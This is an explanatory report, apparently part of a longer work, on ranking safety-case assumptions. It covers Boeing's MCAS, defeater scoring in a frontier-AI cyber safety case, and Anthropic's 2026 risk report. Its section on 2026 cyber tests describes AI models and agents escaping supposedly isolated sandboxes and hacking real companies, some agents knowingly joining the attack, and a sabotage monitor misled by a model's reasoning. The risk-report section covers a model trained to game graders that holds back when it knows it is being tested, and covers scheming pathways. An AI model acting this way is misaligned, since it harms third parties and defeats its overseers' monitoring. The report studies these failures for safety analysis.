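If an engineer assumes that the pilots do not respond in time, the same fault is catastrophic, because MCAS keeps pushing the nose down until the aircraft crashes. The acceptable frequency falls from once in 100,000 flight hours to once in a billion, a factor of 10,000. The design also breaks the rule against single failures, however reliable the sensor is. Ranking assumptions by consequence alone puts the assumption that pilots will respond in time at the top of the list, and nobody has to estimate how many pilots would be too slow.

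The design demanded a lot of crews, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose the sensor gives a false high reading once in a million flight hours, a tenth of the rate allowed for a major fault. To keep crashes within the limit of one in a billion hours, crews could fail to cope with no more than one false reading in 1,000. If they failed to cope with one in ten, there would be a crash every 10 million hours, 100 times the limit. The two accidents happened within two years of the aircraft entering service. If crews failed to cope with only one false reading in 1,000, we would expect about 2,000 such readings for every two crashes.

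Boeing also had a version of MCAS that depended less on how quickly pilots recognised a fault, which it had already put on the KC-46, a military refuelling aircraft. According to the House committee, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. Pilots could deactivate it by pulling back on the stick.

### The case for giving pilots credit

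Some reliance on pilots is unavoidable. If manufacturers graded every fault as though the crew did nothing, many would be rated catastrophic, and the grades would no longer help engineers decide what to check first. Replacing the pilot's response with automation also adds new ways to fail, and MCAS was an automatic function. The runaway stabiliser procedure was well established, and the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight regained control by using the cutout switches. Boeing could therefore reasonably expect some crews to cope.

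This is a good argument for giving pilots credit in the final design, but a weaker one for doing so when deciding what to check. Engineers can grade each fault twice, once assuming the crew responds as expected and once assuming a late response or none. If the gap between the two grades is large, safety depends heavily on the crew, and engineers should check the assumption about their response early. The manufacturer can use the less severe grade once tests with realistic alerts and ordinary airline pilots support it. Many faults would have such a gap, but engineers could start with those where the crew would have to respond quickly or in a confusing cockpit.

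The NTSB did not ask the FAA to stop giving pilots credit either. It made seven recommendations:

- The FAA should require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account how all possible alerts affect pilots' recognition and response, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
- It should require the same of manufacturers of other US-certified airliners.
- It should inform foreign regulators and encourage them to consider whether their own processes need to change.
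- It should develop sound methods for validating assumptions about pilots.
- It should then write these methods into its rules and guidance.
- It should develop design standards for systems that help pilots see which failure to deal with first.
- Once those standards exist, it should require such systems on airliners.

### What US rules and guidance now require

The FAA revised its main rule on system safety in August 2024. Under the revised rule, a catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure, a principle already central to the older guidance. The rule also requires that crews receive the information they need to respond to unsafe conditions in time.

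The accompanying guidance is voluntary, but it carries out a 2020 instruction from Congress to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should verify that the aircraft provides the necessary warnings, that pilots will recognise them, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. It should also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all. Crew action should not replace appropriate system design. If a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA advises it to add a margin or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty.

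This comes close to rating the fault's severity as if the assumption were false. But the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Once the manufacturer has judged that the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can treat the pilots' action as successful. The crew therefore still gets either full credit or none, and a poor simulator test could lead to the same mistake again. Reaction times were also still under review after the 2024 changes, and the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on how to determine them by the end of 2025, according to Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update*.

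## A cyber misuse safety case for AI: scoring which doubts to investigate first

The Boeing engineer who asked in 2012 whether a fault could become catastrophic if pilots reacted slowly raised a specific doubt about an assumption. Such a doubt is called a defeater in safety cases because confirming it would undermine a claim. A safety case for an advanced AI model can have many defeaters at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to decide which to investigate first.

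### A claim that the model lacks the ability

The cyber misuse safety case began as a template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Its main claim is that deploying an AI model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. It relies on an inability argument, meaning that the model could not give attackers significant help even without safeguards. If a model has this ability, its developer needs a different argument, for example that controls prevent the harm.

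To test the model for known types of attack, the developer first describes the easiest routes to harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden text. The results should show that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. This inference relies on the assumption that the exercises represent real attacks. The template records such assumptions as side-claims, each attached to the reasoning step that depends on it.

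Nobody can write a test for a type of attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template therefore relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an effective response. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part with invented details. In their version, the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and an attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The seven-day claim depends on three narrower ones:

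- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

A side-claim is that these activities follow one another without delay. The three periods already add up to seven days, so there is no slack. All three activities have to work, so they form a single mitigative barrier. The case as a whole is an argument from inability, but this part covers the possibility that the tests missed a dangerous ability, in which case people would have to limit the harm.

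### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

The team assessed the case using Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building and judging safety cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they require a justification so well supported that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision, a standard they call indefeasibility.

Developers first build the positive case, in which every step must follow logically and every piece of evidence must be strong enough for them to accept the claim it supports. They then search for defeaters. Some doubts will remain because the world is uncertain. For example, engineers might design a system to tolerate two faults because they have good reason to think that is enough, but a third fault is still possible. The developers judge the likelihood and consequences of each residual doubt and record whether they accept it.

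A defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, to doubt the quality of its evidence, or to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. In the cyber case, the evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful test of the emergency procedure. The side-claim that the test represented real conditions starts as an unverified assumption. It gains a defeater that somebody can investigate when a reviewer points to evidence that decision-makers under pressure to keep a system online have not followed the shutdown procedure.

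The monitoring claim also has a defeater. Without AI, attackers have used new methods, and their attacks went undetected for many weeks.

Investigators either refute a defeater or sustain it. If they sustain it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Until they decide, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The developer therefore has to deal with all the defeaters eventually, but the order affects how soon it finds a fatal problem and how much work it wastes. If the model is already in use, finding the problem sooner also reduces how long people are exposed to the danger.

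Barrett and colleagues recommend seeking defeaters first from the team, then from others in the company and finally from outsiders, because developers are motivated to conclude that their own system is safe. An assumption that nobody has questioned has no defeater, so the method cannot rank it.

### The order of investigation

The method has three steps.

1. **Start with doubts about the reasoning.** One such doubt would be whether monitoring, revision and shutdown really follow one another without delay. If staff took two days to start the revision after detecting an attack, the response would take nine days, even if every activity met its own deadline.
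2. **Next, take the doubts that would force the widest redesign if they proved right.** A large change made late can invalidate earlier tests and analysis.
3. **Score the remaining doubts, and investigate those with the highest scores first.**

The formula is:

score = (probability weight × probability + impact weight × impact) ÷ (effort weight × effort)

Probability is the estimated chance that investigators will sustain the doubt. Impact is the increase in confidence in the main claim if they refute the doubt. Effort is the team's judgement of how much work the investigation will take. All three range from 0 to 1, and the team chooses the weights in advance.

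In the worked example, neither doubt challenges a reasoning step, and Barrett and colleagues judged that neither would require a much more difficult change than the other. That judgment is debatable, because if the monitoring doubt is right, the developer might have to reduce the model's ability to carry out novel attacks and test it again, whereas giving an independent authority oversight of shutdown decisions might be enough to resolve the shutdown doubt. If the two changes are treated as equally difficult, which doubt to investigate first depends on the score, calculated here with every weight set to 1.

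| | Monitoring doubt | Shutdown doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 | (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85 |

The monitoring doubt ranks first, but this order depends on hypothetical inputs. If the estimated effort to investigate the shutdown doubt were less than about 0.49 instead of 0.8, the shutdown doubt would rank first.

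The team also tried to estimate probabilities by asking 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts in different fields and revise their estimates over several rounds. The resulting estimates were a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring and a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage shutdowns. Estimates typically varied by about six percentage points across ten repeated runs, more than the four-point gap between these two. Agreement between runs shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the instances could all share the same error. On 100 general forecasting questions, the procedure was better calibrated than the human forecasts used for comparison, but those questions were not about safety cases.

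### How the confidence figures arise

The impacts of 0.08 and 0.03 come from a calculation of confidence in the seven-day claim. Each of the three narrower claims has two probabilities, one for the claim given its evidence and one for the side-claim behind that evidence. The seventh probability is for the side-claim that the activities follow without delay. If the seven are independent and all must hold, confidence in the seven-day claim is their product.

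| Component | Baseline | Monitoring doubt refuted | Shutdown doubt refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: claim given evidence | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Monitoring: side-claim | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Revision: claim given evidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Revision: side-claim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shutdown: claim given evidence | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Shutdown: side-claim | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No delay between activities | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
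| **Confidence in the seven-day claim** | **0.174** | **0.247** | **0.196** |
| **Gain over the baseline** | | **0.073** | **0.022** |

These inputs are also hypothetical. Barrett and colleagues rounded the three results to 0.17, 0.25 and 0.20 before subtracting, so their gains are 0.08 and 0.03. Using the unrounded gains changes the scores only slightly, to 1.37 and 0.84.

A more serious problem is the choice of which number to raise. The shutdown doubt is about the side-claim that the test was realistic, but the calculation leaves that side-claim at 0.7 and raises the number for the evidence. Raising the side-claim to 0.9 instead would give a gain of about 0.050, more than twice the calculated gain.

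The calculation also assumes that refuting a doubt makes people more confident than they were before anyone raised it. This is reasonable if the investigation produced new evidence, but refuting a doubt might only restore the earlier level of confidence, with no gain over the baseline. Barrett and colleagues leave this question open elsewhere in their study.

### What the score measures

The score measures confidence in a claim, and the formula has no term for harm or the loss of a barrier. A doubt about protecting a power grid and a doubt about blocking nuisance emails would get the same score if they had the same probability, impact and effort.

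If either doubt in the example is right, the seven-day response fails, so the two tie when ranked by number of barriers lost. The score doesn't include how long each failure would delay the response, so the harm could still differ a great deal. Suppose an attack does $1 billion of damage in seven days and continues at the same rate. If monitoring takes six weeks to detect it and the other two activities meet their deadlines, the attack lasts 48 days and costs about $6.9 billion. If monitoring works but managers delay the shutdown by a week, the attack lasts 14 days and costs $2 billion. The monitoring doubt again comes first, but a long enough refusal to shut down would reverse the order.

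Like Fussell-Vesely importance in reactor analysis, the gain in confidence measures how much an improvement would help, not how much damage a false assumption would do. The formula also combines the probability that the doubt is right with a gain that occurs only if the doubt is wrong. A ranking by expected harm would multiply the probability that the doubt is right by the harm that would follow, as in the example of barriers X, Y and Z.

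Another problem with adding probability and impact is that the confidence calculation, which takes most of the work, hardly affects the result. The gain in confidence contributes only 0.08 to the monitoring doubt's numerator of 0.83. Without the gains, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, in the same order. In a full safety case the gains would matter even less, because multiplying by the confidence in other necessary claims makes each one smaller.

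If the formula multiplied probability by impact and then divided by effort, the monitoring doubt would score 0.100 and the shutdown doubt 0.024. The first score would be about four times the second, compared with about 1.6 times under the published formula. With unrounded gains, the ratio is about five.

The order stays the same here, but it could change for other doubts. Suppose two doubts take equal effort to investigate. The first has a probability of 0.9 and no impact on confidence, while the second has a probability of 0.3 and an impact of 0.5. Adding probability and impact ranks the first higher, by 0.9 to 0.8, even though refuting it would not change confidence. Multiplying them gives the first a score of zero, so the second ranks higher.

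Barrett and colleagues note that the impacts were about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and they advise teams to test how the weights affect the order. A larger impact weight would help offset this difference, but the effort weight cannot change the order because it divides every score by the same number. A short-staffed team that wanted effort to count for more would need a different formula, such as one that divides by the square of effort.

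The formula could still help a team whose doubts concern equally serious harms, because it makes the team write down its estimates of probability and effort. If the harms differ, the team should first sort the doubts by what would happen if each doubt turned out to be right.

### The confidence that seven components need

With the hypothetical inputs, confidence in the seven-day claim is about 17%. Barrett and colleagues also calculated that reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, assuming all seven have the same probability (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

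A second method, the sum of doubts, gives almost the same answer. It adds up the doubt in each component and subtracts the total from 1. A total doubt of 5% spread evenly over seven components is about 0.7% each. With the original inputs, the doubts add up to 1.5, so the method gives a confidence of zero.

The team expects such high confidence to be extremely difficult to achieve, especially for predictions such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. The seven components are also only a small part of the case. If 70 components all had to hold, each would need about 99.93% confidence to give the same 95% overall.

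The product method assumes that the components are independent, but the same budget and staff may support monitoring, revision and shutdown. When every component must hold, shared causes can make the product too pessimistic. Two claims with a confidence of 0.8 each give 0.64 if they are independent, but 0.8 if they are always true or false together. With backup barriers, such as the gauge and the switch at Buncefield, shared causes can make the estimate too optimistic. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts, but that method gives a lower limit on confidence that holds even if the doubts are related.

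With both methods, dividing an argument into more explicit claims also lowers the calculated confidence, even if the extra detail makes the argument better. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the figures by hand to compensate, but this makes the figures more subjective. Its developers recommend using the numbers to compare arguments, not as absolute measures of confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods for assessing confidence and one had a positive view.

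A different structure could reduce the confidence that each component needs. Suppose two arguments each give 80% confidence in a claim, and the claim fails only if both are wrong. If their doubts are independent, the combined confidence is 96%. Engineers can do something similar with the system itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that if engineers can provide only weak assurance for one component, they usually need another to compensate, such as a simpler guard that checks the first component's behaviour.

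Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is limited because it treats defeaters as independent. But one defeater may be more likely to be right if another is. One test may settle two defeaters, so that investigating them together takes less effort than investigating them separately. A redesign that deals with one defeater may make another irrelevant. The team proposed further work on defeaters that depend on one another.

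Residual doubts about novel attacks are also hard to judge. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess the risk of such a doubt before accepting it, but nobody can foresee these attacks, which is why the template relies on monitoring. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it.

### Later work on defeaters

Later studies have mostly described defeaters in words instead of scoring them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the work. They listed 20 defeaters, some of which Google DeepMind had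 already identified, and scored none of them.

The reviewers rated the strength of the evidence in five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They gave no numerical estimates because the judgements were highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. For example, nine of the eleven tests of whether the model understood its own situation were variations on one task, in which the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file. The reviewers also did not assess overall confidence in the case, because too many defeaters were unresolved. Instead, they developed three counter-arguments against parts that much of the case depended on.

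Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried another approach in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026). They imagined a robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code, and they labelled the severity of defeaters as high or moderate. Once they found serious defeaters in one branch of the argument, they stopped developing that branch and looked for a change to the controls, the system or the decision. This can save more effort than ranking every doubt. Their case also included a claim about taking the system down. One challenge to that claim was that code in products already shipped would remain there after the company switched the agent off.

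*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each doubt. The form covers severity, potential impact and likelihood, and lists every part of the argument that the doubt affects. One sample card concerns a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument assumes that this provides redundancy, but combining poorly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate confidence figures, or list many minor doubts while leaving out serious ones. A ranking of such a list could look rigorous but omit the most important doubt.

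Barrett and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable models. They pointed to the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI agents had shown when breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers of these models will have to rely more on controls, as the novel-attack part of the cyber case already did. Doubts about monitoring and shutdown will then be doubts about the main protection against harm.

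## AI cybersecurity tests in 2026: the assumption that the test environment was isolated

The cyber misuse case relies on practice attacks to find out what a model can do. Running these tests safely depends on another assumption, that the model cannot reach any real system during them. In 2026 this assumption proved false in tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the models broke into outside organisations' systems.

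### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July the AI company Anthropic reported three such intrusions by its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI disclosed a similar event. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. In September it reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others as serious.

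All four cases occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside system and read one person's information | The run used up its budget |
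| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, and took user data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into several outside systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

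Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and neither had carefully checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Hanford had a similar problem when one group was waiting for resin experiments that another group believed were complete.

Anthropic had switched off its classifiers, the programs that block prohibited cyber activity in its released models, to measure what the models could do without them. It kept the models' safety training. Anthropic wrote in its July report that this arrangement was "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Monitoring was also limited. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

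Other developers also relied on Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, CNN) reports that a Meta spokesperson blamed an intrusion by the company's Muse Spark model on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during an Irregular test, according to a report quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). OpenAI also acknowledged a case in Irregular's environment, separate from its better-known incident with Hugging Face. Competing companies, as well as multiple barriers, therefore depended on the same assumption that the test environment was isolated.

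### A tested sandbox at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that, before the incident, the company had tested and validated its sandbox, the closed-off virtual computers in which its AI agents worked. But the agents could use a shared internal service to install software. In July they exploited previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

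OpenAI also meant the agents to be isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The three investigated for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and note that the software service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. A review of the design could have revealed this before any agent did. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's own account, so its statement that it had validated the sandbox has no independent support.

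OpenAI had relaxed its other protections much as Anthropic had. It ran these tests without the classifiers, instructions and automatic reviews that protect its public products, and without the monitors that read models' written reasoning. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

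Staff had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced an alert from a security tool to a cyber test, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI blocked the known routes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

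By 5 July, the claim that the sandbox was secure warranted the label "defeated", as did the claim that Buncefield's gauge was reliable. The repairs supported the claim that OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the tests depended on the much stronger claim that the agents could not find another route.

### The barriers that depended on isolation

Four barriers could have protected an outside company from a practice attack, and all of them depended on isolation to some extent.

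| Barrier | What isolation was supposed to ensure | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Network separation | The model could not reach real systems | The model reached them |
| Safeguards such as classifiers | Switching them off was harmless | They were not there to block the attack |
| The model's own restraint | Anything it attacked was part of the exercise | Models attacked real targets |
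| Monitoring | Staff could safely review a sample later | Intrusions went unnoticed for days or months |

Whether the model held back depended partly on what the developer told it. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident for Opus 4.7 with changed information. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays with the original information, in 23% when a notice on the company's system prohibited access, and in none when the instructions prohibited it.

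Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Strong hints that the internet was real made it more likely to write that it was, but did not significantly change its actions. It stopped using its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. The replays used edited transcripts and imitation responses, so the percentages may not hold in a real test. OpenAI's case differed because some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

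The false statement about isolation could also have weakened monitoring. Anthropic later gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor designed to catch sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that reads the model's mistaken reasoning is not an independent barrier.

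### Grading the assumption

The isolation assumption gets the highest possible priority when ranked by barriers lost, because all four are lost or weakened if it is false. An engineer who counted only the barriers in use during Anthropic's tests could easily have missed this, because the classifiers were already off and the open connection did not disable them. The count has to include every barrier that was removed or reduced because people trusted the assumption. A register could list those barriers with the assumption, just as Hanford's register needed to record the structural margin behind its earthquake assumption.

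Calculating risk requires more information. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer runs 100,000 tests a year and believes that only one in 1,000 has an open connection. Among runs with an open connection and no safeguards, one in 20,000 leads to an intrusion, and the usual safeguards would stop 99 out of 100 intrusions. The one-in-20,000 rate is close to the result of Anthropic's July search, which found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Some of the 141,006 runs may have had no open connection, in which case the rate among runs that did would be higher.

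| | Intrusions per year with safeguards | Intrusions per year without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation works as believed | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Every connection is open | 0.05 | 5 |
| Risk achievement worth | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Switching off the safeguards made a failure of isolation 100 times as damaging. The added number of intrusions reflects this, rising from about 0.05 a year to about 5, but the risk achievement worth is the same in both columns because it is a ratio. An analyst who assumed the tests ran with the released product's safeguards would have used the wrong column.

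The grade also depends on how often a connected model attacks something real, which nobody had measured before these incidents. Suppose the developer's limit is one intrusion in ten years, or 0.1 a year. If an analyst had guessed that one connected run in 10 million would lead to an intrusion, the calculated rate without safeguards would have been 0.01 a year, even with every connection open. That is well within the limit, so the assumption would not have been key in the NRC's sense. At one in 20,000, the rate is 5 a year, which is 50 times the limit. The number of barriers lost is the same for both guesses, so it was the safer basis for deciding what to check.

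### Explanations and criticism

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as intended. The models had false information and had mostly treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. It now attributed their behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which they discounted evidence that the internet was real, and to reckless pursuit of the task.

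This revision adds a second assumption to the register, that a model will stop when it finds evidence that its target is real. The research model did stop, but this is weak support because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. A sealed network would have prevented the intrusions, but nobody would have learned how rarely the model stopped.

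Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the disclosures involving its customers all refer to one underlying issue and are not materially separate incidents. It adds that such events occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, replied that a shared root cause does not make several intrusions one incident. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, he also objected that outsiders could not test anything in the post.

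Woodward is right about the harm, which has to be counted separately for each victim. The common cause matters more for ranking the assumption, though, because one check of Irregular's environment could have protected several developers' tests. The low rate is not very reassuring because developers run these tests many thousands of times.

Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave several explanations for why a fictional company shared its name with a real website. It cited human oversight and the site's obscurity, and elsewhere warned that new websites can appear after a test is designed. Rechecking names before each run would directly address only the last explanation.

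Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter calling such misconfigurations unacceptable and asking for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic paused its external cyber tests and resumed them under new rules, which it also follows internally:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
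- Before the test, the model tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that the task can be solved.
- The prompt sets out which targets and actions are allowed.
- A live monitor that knows those limits alerts a person and ends any run that breaks them.

The rules also tell testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the description becomes false.

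OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building automated attacks to test its isolation continuously, since changes to a system can invalidate an earlier check. A more capable model can also invalidate a check by finding a route that earlier models missed.

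The company Irregular plans to document each test's assumptions with its customers and to revalidate the setup before each run. Anthropic has given METR access for an independent investigation of the four incidents, separate from METR's review of Anthropic's risk report.

### The problem of hindsight

Anyone ranking these assumptions now would put isolation first because it is known to have failed. A team planning the tests in January 2026 would have had a longer and less obvious list, which might have included the assumption that the tasks could be solved. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the company's test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The list might also have included the assumption that a model could abandon a broken task. Opus 4.6 tried to do so eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software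 prevented it.

These assumptions failed too, while others on such a list presumably held and went unnoticed. Ranking isolation first after the event is therefore only weak evidence that a method works. The best evidence that people could have ranked it highly at the time is that the developers had deliberately switched off their safeguards. They could have counted the barriers that depended on isolation without knowing about any incident.

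It was harder to judge how likely the assumption was to fail. Anthropic had run cyber tests since February 2025 without noticing an intrusion, but this was weak evidence of isolation because intrusions could go unnoticed. Nobody found the January intrusion until August, and the two victims that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed theirs. Buncefield's defect log had the same weakness, since it did not include the gauge's failures.

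To test a ranking method more fairly, investigators would fix the list of assumptions and their scores before the work starts, then compare how often high- and low-ranked assumptions prove false. They would have to check some low-ranked assumptions as carefully as the high-ranked ones, or they would mostly find errors where they had looked hardest.

Hindsight can also distort the next ranking, because people focus on the last failure. The Record reported that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake online personas and sent phishing emails to real software developers. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and relied on it to stay within its task, so even a perfect check of isolation would have made no difference.

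## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and METR's review: which assumptions carry the conclusion

On 14 August, two weeks after disclosing its models' intrusions during cyber tests, Anthropic published a broader safety argument, its *Risk Report* (2026). The report covers the period up to 15 July and concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low. METR reviewed the argument in October and agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited.

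### The argument for low risk

The argument covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. The danger is that a model with broad access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic does not count honest mistakes or sloppy code.

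Anthropic divides misalignment into known and unknown forms. It then divides the unknown forms into pervasive misalignment, which would show up across many kinds of input, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances and is easier for tests to miss. For each form, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

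Known misalignment certainly exists, so its low rating depends on the harm being limited and the safeguards being effective. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. That judgment matters a great deal because Anthropic thinks safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. It rates the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment as low, but with less confidence.

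Anthropic rated the risk very low in February. Its separate April risk report on the Mythos Preview model still called the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August the company raised the rating to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's view that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating. The change therefore reflects greater doubt about the argument more than the discovery of a new route to catastrophe.

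### Three supports and their assumptions

Anthropic bases its claims on three things: limits on what the models can do, training that shapes their behaviour, and safeguards such as monitoring. The table lists the main assumptions under each, plus two that the whole argument depends on.

| Support | Assumption | How Anthropic checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | The models cannot work against their overseers without leaving visible signs | Tested: whether they can reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise actions and misbehave selectively |
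| Limited capability | A catastrophe would require more successful steps than current models can manage | Judged, by considering what each pathway would require |
| Training | The new models resemble earlier ones, in which Anthropic found no severe pervasive misalignment | Inferred from similar training and past experience |
| Training | Normal training does not produce severe misalignment that stays hidden | Tested indirectly, with models deliberately trained to misbehave |
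| Training | Behaviour in assessments is a reasonable guide to behaviour in use | Partly tested, including for models that recognise an assessment |
| Safeguards | A harmful plan would take several attempts, monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then stop it | Partly tested: Anthropic evaluated its monitors, and a METR staff member looked for weaknesses |
| Whole argument | The eight pathways leave out nothing important | Judged |
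| Whole argument | Nobody has deliberately built misalignment into the models | Argued from difficulty and lack of motive |

A model that could conceal its abilities might also conceal them during the tests for hidden abilities. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. Much of the evidence about training and monitoring is that no serious misbehaviour has been seen, which is reassuring only if it would have been visible.

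One Anthropic experiment shows how an assessment can mislead when the model knows what is being measured. Anthropic trained an early version of its Opus 4.8 model to seek high scores by any available means. The model often cheated when it had a concept of a grader, but otherwise looked fairly well aligned. When Anthropic described a set of impossible coding tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was holding back because the test rewarded not cheating. The same description barely changed the behaviour of the version without the extra training. The misbehaviour was still easy to see in ordinary tests, which supports Anthropic's view that such training leaves visible traces.

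The argument for monitoring relies heavily on the assumption that a harmful plan needs several attempts. Suppose monitors have a 20% chance of detecting any one attempt. If a model makes ten attempts and the chances are independent, monitors will detect at least one about 89% of the time. If all ten attempts exploit the same blind spot, the chance of detection could be close to zero. If one attempt is enough to cause the harm, the chance stays at 20%. The number of attempts a plan needs therefore matters as much as the quality of the monitors.

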